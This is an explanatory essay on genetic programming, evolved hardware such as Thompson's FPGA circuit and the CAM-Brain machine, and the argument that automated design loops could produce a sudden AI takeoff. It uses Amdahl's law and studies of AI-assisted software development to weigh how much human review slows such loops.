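# Genetic programming, automated design loops and the case for a sudden AI takeoff

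## Genetic programming and the argument for a sudden takeoff

Genetic programming is a method for breeding computer programs. A computer generates random programs, runs each one, scores how well it performs a set task, and builds new programs out of the better ones. It repeats the cycle until a program can do the task or the process reaches a set limit. Nobody writes the final program or chooses the steps that lead to it. Engineers have used the method to design circuits, antennas and industrial controllers as well as software, since a program can also be a set of instructions for building something.

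Genetic programming is a type of evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates, varies them, tests them and keeps the better ones. In genetic programming the candidates are programs. As Koza (2010) recounts in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Alan Turing listed a "genetical or evolutionary search" among three routes to machine intelligence in 1948, though he did not picture a population or anything like sexual recombination. John Holland's 1975 genetic algorithm had both. Several researchers evolved small programs in the 1980s, and a 1992 book by John Koza of Stanford University gave the field much of its standard form.

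An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is sudden if it takes days to months rather than years to decades. Some writers see genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search, as a small working model of how a sudden takeoff could happen, because it produces designs without an engineer first having to understand them. How well the model applies to AI takeoff depends on what the search does at each step and what people still supply.

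### One run, step by step

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008), the standard textbook treatment, represents programs as trees. The expression x² + 1 becomes a tree with a plus sign at the top. One branch holds the number 1, and the other holds a multiplication sign with two x's below it. Variables and constants are always at the tips, and operations are where branches meet. Trees are useful because a computer can move a branch from one program to another and still have a program that runs, whereas splicing two halves of ordinary code would mostly produce gibberish.

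Even with trees, any branch may end up beneath any operation, so every operation has to accept whatever it receives. Division by zero, for instance, would crash the run, so programmers usually use a "protected" division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

People make five decisions before anything evolves. They choose the variables and constants, the operations, the automatic test that scores each program, the settings of the run (most importantly the population size), and the rule for stopping. The first two decisions determine which programs the search can find. For example, a run that has only numbers, x and the four arithmetic operations can approximate the exponential function but cannot express it exactly. The test is called the evaluator, and the score it gives a program is that program's fitness.

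Poli and colleagues work through a toy problem in which the computer searches for a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Their evaluator runs each candidate at 21 points (−1.0, −0.9, ..., 1.0) and adds up the absolute differences between its output and the correct values, so a perfect program scores zero. The population has just four programs, which the computer assembles at random.

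| Random program | Gap from the target at a point x, ignoring sign | Sum over 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | x² | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | x | 11.0 |
| 2 | x² + x − 1 | 17.98 |
| x | x² + 1 | 28.7 |

None of the four is any good. The best of them is a straight line, and the target is a curve.

The next step is selection, which chooses parents at random but favors programs with better scores. The worst program still has some chance of becoming a parent, and the best isn't guaranteed to be chosen. A common variant, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the best score. The size of the winner's margin doesn't matter, which keeps one unusually good program from producing too much of the next generation and leaving it with little variety.

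The computer then fills the next generation in three ways. It copies x + 1 unchanged. It mutates the constant program 2 by replacing a randomly chosen branch with a newly generated one, x ÷ x, which always equals 1, and this reduces the error from 17.98 to 11.0. It fills the remaining two places by crossover, which grafts a branch from one parent onto another. One crossover produces x again, and the other produces a program that solves the problem.

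| | Program as built | Simplified | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| Second parent | (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| Child | 1 + ((x + 1) × x) | x² + x + 1 | 0 |

Crossover picked one point at random in each parent. It replaced the first x inside the multiplication with the branch x + 1. The run then ended because the error was below 0.1, as the stopping rule required.

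Poli and colleagues describe the child as taking its square term from one parent and its linear and constant terms from the other, but the constant actually comes from the first parent, and the second parent's 1 becomes the coefficient of x. The procedure doesn't represent terms or coefficients. It moved a branch to a new place, and the resulting expression scored zero.

The example is also very lucky. With x² + 1 as the first parent and every node equally likely to be the cutting point, 6 of the 25 possible pairs of cuts give exactly the right answer. The odds are far lower on real problems, and no run is guaranteed to succeed. Practitioners normally use at least 500 programs, often many more, and run them for ten to fifty generations, with crossover traditionally producing about 90 percent of the offspring. Testing 500 programs on 21 points over fifty generations takes 525,000 program executions,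 and testing usually limits population size far more than storage does. Programs also tend to grow during a run, a problem called bloat, so people commonly cap their size or depth.

To evolve a physical object, engineers change the operations that make up the programs. For a circuit, the operations insert transistors, capacitors and resistors. Running the program builds the circuit, and the evaluator scores how the circuit behaves.

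### Who does what in a design loop

A genetic programming run is one kind of design loop, a repeated cycle of proposing designs, testing them and choosing which to build on next. Engineers follow the same cycle. In a small engineering team, the same few people may set the goal, propose candidates, test them and select among them. In genetic programming, people set the goal and the computer repeats the other three steps thousands of times. Crossover and mutation generate the candidates, the evaluator tests them, and the weighted lottery selects among them.

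The evaluator defines the goal. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page on the website of Koza's company, uses the same quadratic example and describes the purpose of the fitness measure as "to specify what the human wants". The fitness measure also limits how much the loop can improve a program. Once a program scores zero error on the quadratic, the loop cannot improve its score, and a computer a million times faster would not produce a better answer.

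*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers on self-improving AI, sorts systems by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the surveyed work falls in the second group.

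The speed of the loop depends mainly on whether each turn has to wait for a person. A researcher may spend a month on the indispensable work of writing an evaluator, but the run then goes at machine speed unless someone must also approve every candidate. If the automatic part of a turn takes one hour and human review takes a day, making the machine ten times faster cuts the turn only from 25 hours to 24.1. Without the reviewer, the faster machine would complete ten turns an hour.

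The job of setting the goal is harder to hand over than the other three. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish "bounded" self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from an open-ended kind in which the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement. Ordinary genetic programming is bounded. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate problem that better verification does not solve.

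### Good's intelligence explosion

The claim that machines could improve machines until they far surpass people goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected such a machine by 2000. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces an earlier version of Good's idea to 1959.

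Good's version of the argument depends on understanding how thinking works. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that designing such a machine will require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and then offers a theory of how the brain operates. In this account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine because they have learned how thinking works, and that machine builds the next one because it is a better designer than they are.

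Evolutionary search might also drive a sudden takeoff, because it might find better AI designs without a theory of intelligence, just as crossover found x² + x + 1 without any understanding of algebra. Evolution produced human minds without foresight. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that people should therefore be able to produce human-level AI too, and much faster, since they can use their intelligence. Chalmers counts artificial evolution among the possible routes, and adds that if it worked, people could soon go further by improving the evolutionary algorithm and running it for longer.

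On this version, the loop might start before anyone has built a machine as intelligent as a person. Chalmers allows that, in principle, a system well below human level could start it if it could produce a better successor, and that successor could do the same. But he does not think it obvious that any such system exists.

### The argument in five steps

The case for a sudden takeoff from blind search draws its parts from several writers. Put together, it runs as follows.

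1. Human designers work slowly and can grasp only so much complexity.
2. Automated search does not share those limits.
3. People can aim automated search at AI, and at the search method itself.
4. Returns to research do not fall faster than the loop speeds up.
5. Therefore progress turns sudden once people leave the loop.

Returns to research means how much further progress a given increase in research effort buys as the easier improvements run out.

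*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the fullest account of the limits on human designers in AI. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, describes the usual approach to AI research as a two-phase plan in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, then work out how to combine them. The second phase is more daunting because a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts, each opaque in itself, would be very hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations that Clune could point to in 2019 had roughly six to thirteen parts. Academic culture adds to the difficulty because it rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

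The second premise is that a search can get past the limits of human comprehension. This requires search to reach good designs that people could not have reached by reasoning. Search still has limits of its own, since running the tests takes resources and the evaluator must measure the right thing. O'Reilly's *Artificial intelligence and the future of design* makes a strong version of the claim, predicting designs whose rationale no human can articulate, drawn from a space too large for ordinary human iteration. Evolved hardware is the natural place to check the premise. Examples include a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip, an antenna that NASA evolved for a spacecraft, and the CAM-Brain machine, a special-purpose computer for evolving neural networks. Koza's long series of experiments adds a measure of what more computing power achieved. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's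 evolutionary coding agent, is harder to interpret as evidence because a language model writes its variations, so they are no longer blind.

Using search to design AI was already a research programme when Clune wrote. The proposal was to automate the design of the neural network's architecture, the learning algorithm that trains it, and the environments in which it learns. Clune pointed out that automatically discovered architectures had already beaten hand-designed ones on two standard image-recognition benchmarks, and that evolution is proof that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, though it required "unfathomable amounts of computation". Experiments in evolving learning algorithms, and estimates of how much computation it would take to repeat natural evolution, are relevant to this half of the third premise. AlphaEvolve is also relevant, because some of its discoveries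 feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

An ordinary genetic programming run does not improve its own search method. The programs in generation fifty may be far better than those in generation zero, but the crossover procedure that produced them is still the one people installed at the start. For this reason, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classifies genetic programming as plain self-improvement, where the easy gains come first and later ones become rarer and smaller. Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to get "better at getting better". *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for today's AI agents, which make training and other processes more efficient, but not the research process that produces those gains.

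Some programs already search for better search algorithms, and *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (2023) surveys this field. But a loop is recursive only if the improved version carries out the next round. Even then, that version might be better at its tasks but no better at finding further improvements. An ignition test checks for this by comparing how well the improved system and its predecessor find improvements. Three programs that modify their own methods are relevant to this half of the premise: Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built decades before language models, and the recent Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE².

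The remaining issue is how much new cognitive ability a system gains when it invests the ability it has in improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, made this the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). On this point, Chalmers' version of the argument assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10 percent more capable, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the original system. Chalmers also shows how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain might yield only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on. The total improvement would then never pass about 21 percent, however many generations followed, and a faster loop would only reach that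 limit sooner.

Yampolskiy gives a more everyday example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. It might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. A loop aimed at AI could also level off, or it could keep finding new improvements. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves both outcomes open and says the process might stall because methods of feedback and evaluation may not scale fast enough at the quality the loop needs. AI researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The evidence on this premise comes from Koza's returns to computing power, self-modifying programs, and mathematical growth models that give the conditions under which a loop accelerates.

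The conclusion also depends on people leaving the design loop. Even if the first four premises are all true, progress would go only at the pace of human review as long as every cycle had to wait for a person to choose the next experiment or approve the result. The closest present-day test is the work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

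## Human understanding as a limit on the pace of engineering

Having to understand a design before building it limits what engineers can build. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent the 1990s trying to build artificial brains, argued that people could get past this limit if they let evolution design what he called "hyper-complex" systems, for example artificial embryos and nervous systems, even though their internal workings were probably too complicated to analyze (de Garis 1991). He called the method genetic programming, using the term loosely for any evolution of complex systems with a genetic algorithm.

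A device gets harder to analyze as it gains parts, because any part might affect any other. A device with 10 parts has 45 pairs to consider, and a device with 1,000 parts has 499,500. An evolutionary algorithm skips this analysis because it needs only a score for each candidate, and testing a device takes no more effort when nobody can explain how it works. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) described evolved circuits as "beyond the intellectual design limits of human electronic engineers".

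Evolving circuits spared engineers from understanding how each one worked inside, but a person still had to decide what each circuit was for and how to score it. De Garis and Korkin planned to control a robot kitten with a brain of 64,000 separately evolved circuits. They allowed half an hour of human work for each circuit, which their special-purpose machine would then evolve in about a second. The whole brain would therefore take 32,000 hours of human work and about 18 hours of evolution. They estimated that the job would occupy 16 people for two years, and that a brain of a million circuits would need about 250 people.

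### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves also thought that complexity would outrun human understanding, but they drew the opposite conclusion about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would far outstrip human intelligence. In 2011, Allen and Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that faster computers would not be enough. People would also have to write the software, and to do that they would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition.

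Allen and Greaves expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more elaborate their theories become. Each step is harder than the last, so progress does not follow the smooth exponential curve of computer hardware.

AI Impacts' summary of Allen's argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. The brake applies most directly to the first. De Garis's proposal is a version of the third, and if it works, engineers could evolve something as capable as the brain even if scientists still did not understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made a similar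 objection about the second, pointing out that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book his essay attacked, and argued that Allen had greatly overestimated how much there was to understand. The genome contains the brain's design, and Kurzweil estimated that the whole genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which relate to the brain. Many ordinary software systems are bigger. The brain holds far more information than this, but it learns the rest, and a machine could do the same.

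The reply does put an upper limit on the size of the design. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the design is to understand, since a short set of instructions can produce behavior that nobody can predict without running them. Kurzweil conceded that the path from genome to brain is not straightforward. He was also still defending a route that depends on understanding, so he left the stronger objection to others.

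AI has since advanced without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought it needed. Engineers produce language models by training large networks on text and adjusting them according to how well they perform. Training differs from evolution, but it shares the feature that de Garis cared about, which is that engineers score the behavior without specifying the internal workings. This progress is strong evidence against the complexity brake as a barrier to capable AI, but it doesn't settle whether the people who choose, test and approve designs slow the work down.

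### More researchers for the same progress

Computer chips are a good test of whether advances take more and more human effort, because the industry's pace changed so little. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much research it took to keep up that pace. They divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then divided the rate of progress by that number to get research productivity.

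The doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the pace hardly changed, each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to it. The required effort grew by about 7 percent a year over roughly four decades. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

These figures are consistent with a limit on human understanding, but other explanations are possible. The easiest improvements may have come first. Smaller transistors run into physical obstacles however well anyone understands them, and an automated search would run into the same obstacles. Chip density also kept doubling on schedule, because the industry added researchers as the work got harder.

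Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) offers better evidence about understanding itself. Jones, an economist, starts from the observation that nobody is born knowing what a field has already discovered. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have to study longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teammates.

Jones tested this on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. To find out how old inventors were when they started, Jones matched about 56,000 of them to birth dates on a public-records website. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also switched fields less often between one patent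 and the next, which Jones used as a measure of specialization.

In fields where each patent rested on a larger tree of earlier patents, inventors specialized more and worked in bigger teams but, surprisingly, did not start inventing any later. Jones argues that a field requiring many more years of study for the same income would lose recruits, so people entering a deep field learn a narrower part of it instead.

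The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, and teams can grow for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as cheaper communication. Still, the burden of knowledge predicts the combination of later starts, narrower expertise and larger teams, which a shortage of easy discoveries would not obviously produce. Of the two studies, this one better supports the claim that human understanding takes increasing effort. The same data show people coping with this by dividing the knowledge among themselves.

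### Amdahl's law

Neither study measures how long a design loop waits for people, and the waiting sets a limit of its own. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. If people account for a share *p* of each cycle, and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ *s*).

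Suppose a cycle takes ten days, one for human decisions and nine for automatic work. Making the automatic work ten times faster cuts the cycle to 1.9 days, a speedup of 5.3. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the cycle to 1.09 days. If the automatic work took no time at all, the cycle would still take a day, so the speedup can never exceed ten.

| People's share of the original cycle | Automatic part 10× faster | Automatic part 100× faster | Automatic part instant |
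|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| One tenth | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| One hundredth | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
| None | 10× | 100× | No limit |

A tenfold speedup is enormous by historical standards, but it would compress ten years of progress into one, which is too slow for a sudden takeoff measured in days to months. To fit those ten years into a month, the design loop would have to run 120 times faster. Even if the machines' steps took no time, that would be possible only if human work took up less than 1 percent of the original cycle.

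In De Garis and Korkin's plan, by contrast, human decisions would have taken 1,800 of every 1,801 seconds if one person had specified the circuits one after another, so a faster evolution machine would have made almost no difference.

Organizations can change people's share, which the law treats as fixed. They can let machines start the next batch while people review the last one. They can get more automatic work out of each human decision, as genetic programming does when a single evaluator scores thousands of candidates. They can also check the work less carefully.

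### When AI sped up the writing of code

Software development since 2022 has been a large test of this reasoning, because AI tools sped up some stages of the work much more than others. A developer writes code, records a set of changes as a "commit", submits the changes to colleagues as a "pull request", and later publishes a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through these stages. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI when that developer adopted the tool may have been using it privately.

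The gains shrank at almost every step toward a finished product. These are the separate effects of two kinds of tool, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding autonomous agents brings the total increase in commits to 180 percent, compared with a 30 percent increase in releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of the study for MIT Sloan, explains that the researchers did not estimate the autonomous agents' effect on releases, because these agents cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140 percent, which is the like-for-like figure to compare with the 30 percent increase in releases.

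Some of the increase in commits may also come from developers adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who started using Docker, which has no AI in it, made 23 percent more commits in the long run. That increase is too small to explain the effect of the agents.

Demirer and colleagues fit a production model to the pattern and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. At one or above, enough code could raise output without limit.

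Amdahl's law is a special case of their formula for a single stage, with an elasticity of 0.5. The estimate of 0.25 implies a much lower ceiling. If human effort has a weight of one tenth, the maximum gain from unlimited code is tenfold under Amdahl's law, but about 2.2 times with an elasticity of 0.25. The ceiling is this low partly because the calculation holds human effort at each stage fixed, so people whom AI frees from writing code don't move to reviewing it.

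The study is good evidence that speeding up the early stages does not by itself speed up the later ones. It is weaker evidence that human understanding limits the later stages. Demirer told Eastwood that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI is not yet good at them. A count of releases also ignores their size, so a release with three times as many new features still counts once. New apps became more common on the large marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase on any of the four that the researchers examined. That may be because the apps are poor or because users have no time to discover new ones, and faster review would not solve either problem.

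*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split their work to meet the target.

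AI may not have caused the whole gain. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, and could attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to a developer's own use of AI. The rest of the gain came to all developers at once, and the data cannot show whether better models caused it. The company also had generous budgets and many new code repositories, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

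The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also looked less closely. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

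The company's output doubled even though human review was a real constraint. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from their first human review to being merged into the company's code. Output doubled because the company stopped requiring people to review so much of it, which reduced the human share of the cycle in the terms of Amdahl's law. The results therefore do not support what the study's title suggests, that human review capped output.

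It is hard to tell whether quality suffered as a result. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Both measures could easily miss code that is hard to maintain or defects that surface a year later. He and colleagues treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

### Building what no single person understands

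The main objection to the argument is that engineers have always built things that no single person understands, such as the microprocessor. Jones recounts that Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who did, joined them.

Modularity reduces the number of interactions that engineers have to consider. A device with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible interactions between pairs of parts. If engineers divide it into 20 modules of 50 parts and allow modules to affect each other only through agreed connections, each module has 1,225 internal pairs to consider, and there are 190 pairs of modules. The total falls to 24,690, about a twentieth as many, and no engineer has to deal with more than a small part of it. Abstraction reduces the work further, because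 a programmer can use a module after learning what it does without learning how it does it. Tools reduce it further still by letting chip designers describe what a circuit should do while software places transistors that the designers will never look at individually.

The strongest version of the complexity argument fails because organizations can build things that no one person fully understands. Moore's law continued for decades after chips had become too complicated for any one engineer to understand. At most, the evidence from Jones and from Bloom and colleagues supports the claim that progress requires increasing amounts of training, teamwork and coordination.

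Modularity works less well when the parts affect one another. Drawing the boundaries between modules takes some understanding of the whole, and if heat or electrical noise from one module disturbs its neighbors, the count of 24,690 no longer holds. Clune had a similar worry about AI research, where a building block that performs well with some others may fail with the rest. The problem is worse inside a trained neural network, because no engineer drew any boundaries. AI developers mostly cope by testing what the network does, which is much the same trade-off that de Garis proposed.

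De Garis also needed modularity. A single evolved circuit could follow a complicated target signal only for a limited time, so de Garis and Korkin proposed dividing longer tasks among several circuits. Human "brain architects" would decide how thousands of circuits fit together. Evolving a circuit did not require anyone to explain how it worked, but evolution could not yet produce the whole brain at once, and the resulting division of labor looked much like ordinary engineering.

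Modular engineering also has a hidden drawback, which affects the designs people reach more than how fast they work. Engineers suppress stray interactions between parts because they cannot keep track of them. Evolution works without keeping track of them, so if some of those interactions are useful, it could find good designs that a careful engineer would never consider.

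## Evolved hardware: the CAM-Brain machine, Thompson's circuit and NASA's antenna

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let evolution use the stray interactions that engineers suppress. The resulting circuit worked, though nobody has fully explained how part of it did. It also depended on the piece of silicon on which it evolved, which is a serious drawback for mass production.

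### A circuit that depends on the physics of its chip

The experiment in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a new string of bits. It used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, all in one corner. Eighteen bits set what each cell did and where it sent its signals, so a candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits.

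The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells could not tell the tones apart.

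The evaluator tested every candidate on the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output voltage. Fitness rose with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. An earlier version that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 had failed, because evolution needs a score that rewards small improvements. Thompson also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would get zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits.

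Each test took five seconds, so testing a population of 50 over 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The whole run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,800, the best circuit could separate the tones except for some rapid glitches, and the last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

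Thompson then froze cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them made the circuit perform much worse, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbors through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Engineers normally treat the cells of such a chip as switches that are either on or off. Physically, they are amplifiers whose outputs can also take values in between, and the design rules for digital circuits exist largely to suppress that behavior. Thompson imposed none of those rules. The evolved circuit probably used less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though Thompson admitted that a genius might prove this wrong.

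Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not how it measured time. The circuit is completely inactive while the input signal is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the signal falling, it gives the correct output for the length of the pulse that just ended. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. One guess is that a small electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse.

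Partial understanding was still useful. A circuit like this could in principle work for weeks and then suddenly change its behavior, which a five-second test would not reveal. The analysis showed that every high half-cycle of the input returns the whole circuit to the same stable state, so such a delayed failure is very unlikely.

### Designs that work on only one chip

During evolution the chip's temperature varied by about 5°C on either side of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Outside it, at 43°C and at 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on electrical properties that change with temperature.

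Thompson also moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its fitness fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

A later experiment had a much worse result. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same make and model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third produced a signal with a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, though the circuit recovered when it cooled. This circuit was less steady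 than Thompson's to begin with, since its frequency drifted by as much as 100 Hz even on the original chip.

Small manufacturing differences are enough to cause such trouble. Whitley and colleagues also loaded a simple oscillator of their own design onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second. A conventional digital design tolerates differences of this size because engineers leave a margin for them, but an evolved circuit has such a margin only if the evaluator rewards it.

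Evolved circuits are slow to copy when they depend on a particular chip. A factory can make a million chips from one conventional design without repeating the design work. If each chip needed another 100 generations of adjustment, testing at Thompson's pace would add about seven hours per chip. The search is also hard to speed up. Whitley and colleagues could not divide the testing among several chips, because a circuit's score on one chip might not hold on another.

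As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. A circuit that had to work on all ten could use only the physical effects they share, which would rule out some of the strangest designs but not others.

That remedy works only for conditions that somebody thinks to include. An engineer who understands a circuit can often predict what will break it. When nobody understands the circuit, engineers have to rely almost entirely on tests, which provide little information about untested conditions. Accepting a design without an explanation therefore becomes riskier the more settings it has to work in.

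Research on circuits of this kind nearly stopped for two decades. Whitley and colleagues mainly blame the manufacturer, Xilinx, for discontinuing the chip, since other manufacturers kept their configuration file formats secret. They acknowledge that other researchers blamed slow testing and difficulty scaling up. Both explanations could be true, and a new supply of chips would solve only the first problem.

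### How the CAM-Brain machine grew a circuit

De Garis's CAM-Brain project largely avoided the copying problem by evolving circuits within a strictly digital system, where the same string of bits should behave the same way each time. The project began in 1993 at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, and aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Its main tool was the CAM-Brain Machine, which the American company Genobyte built from 72 FPGAs.

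The machine evolved small neural networks called modules. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes each module as occupying a cube of 13,824 cells, 24 along each side. At first, the cells were blank except for some neurons at scattered positions. The neurons sent out growth signals, and a blank cell that received one became part of a branch that carried signals to or from a neuron. The candidate's string of about 91,000 bits included growth instructions for every cell, such as to go straight, turn or split. The branches formed a tangle connecting up to 1,152 neurons.

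To score a module, the machine fed signals into it and recorded the ones and zeros that came out. It converted this output into a wave and added up the differences between that wave and a target wave a person had supplied. It then selected the best modules, combined and mutated their bit strings, and grew the next generation. A typical run evolved a population of 30 to 100 modules over 200 to 600 generations, with up to 60,000 tests in all.

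De Garis and colleagues put the time for a run at about a second, but judging from their other figures, this seems to have been true only of shorter runs. A full-length run, which grows and tests 60,000 modules, requires 829 billion cell updates and would take about 5.5 seconds at the machine's top speed of 152 billion updates a second. An older machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed up to 69 minutes for the same work.

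Before the machine was ready, the group evolved several modules in software simulations. One computed "exclusive or", a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations. Another was a timer that output zeros for 30 steps, ones for 20, and then zeros again. The most impressive responded much more strongly to a line moving across a grid than to random dots, as some cells in a cat's visual system do. De Garis and colleagues said they had no idea how it did this.

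They concluded that evolution could produce better engineering than human designers, but "inferior science". The examples support only the second half of that conclusion. A single standard logic gate computes "exclusive or", and a timer is a routine exercise for an engineer. The group did not compare its motion detector with a human design. It had shown that people could get working circuits without understanding them, but not that those circuits were beyond human designers.

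### What the people still had to do

The machine could hold up to 32,768 modules, and people had to specify each one's inputs, target output and connections to other modules. De Garis and colleagues allowed half an hour per module, as in the plan for 64,000 circuits, so a team of four would need two years to specify 32,000.

The extra speed could achieve little, as the comparison with the older machine shows. This table uses full-length runs and assumes that the four people finish their specifications before evolution begins.

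| Stage, for 32,000 modules | Older machine | CAM-Brain Machine |
|---|---|---|
| People specify the modules | 2 years | 2 years |
| The machine evolves them | 4.2 years | 2 days |
| Total | 6.2 years | 2 years |

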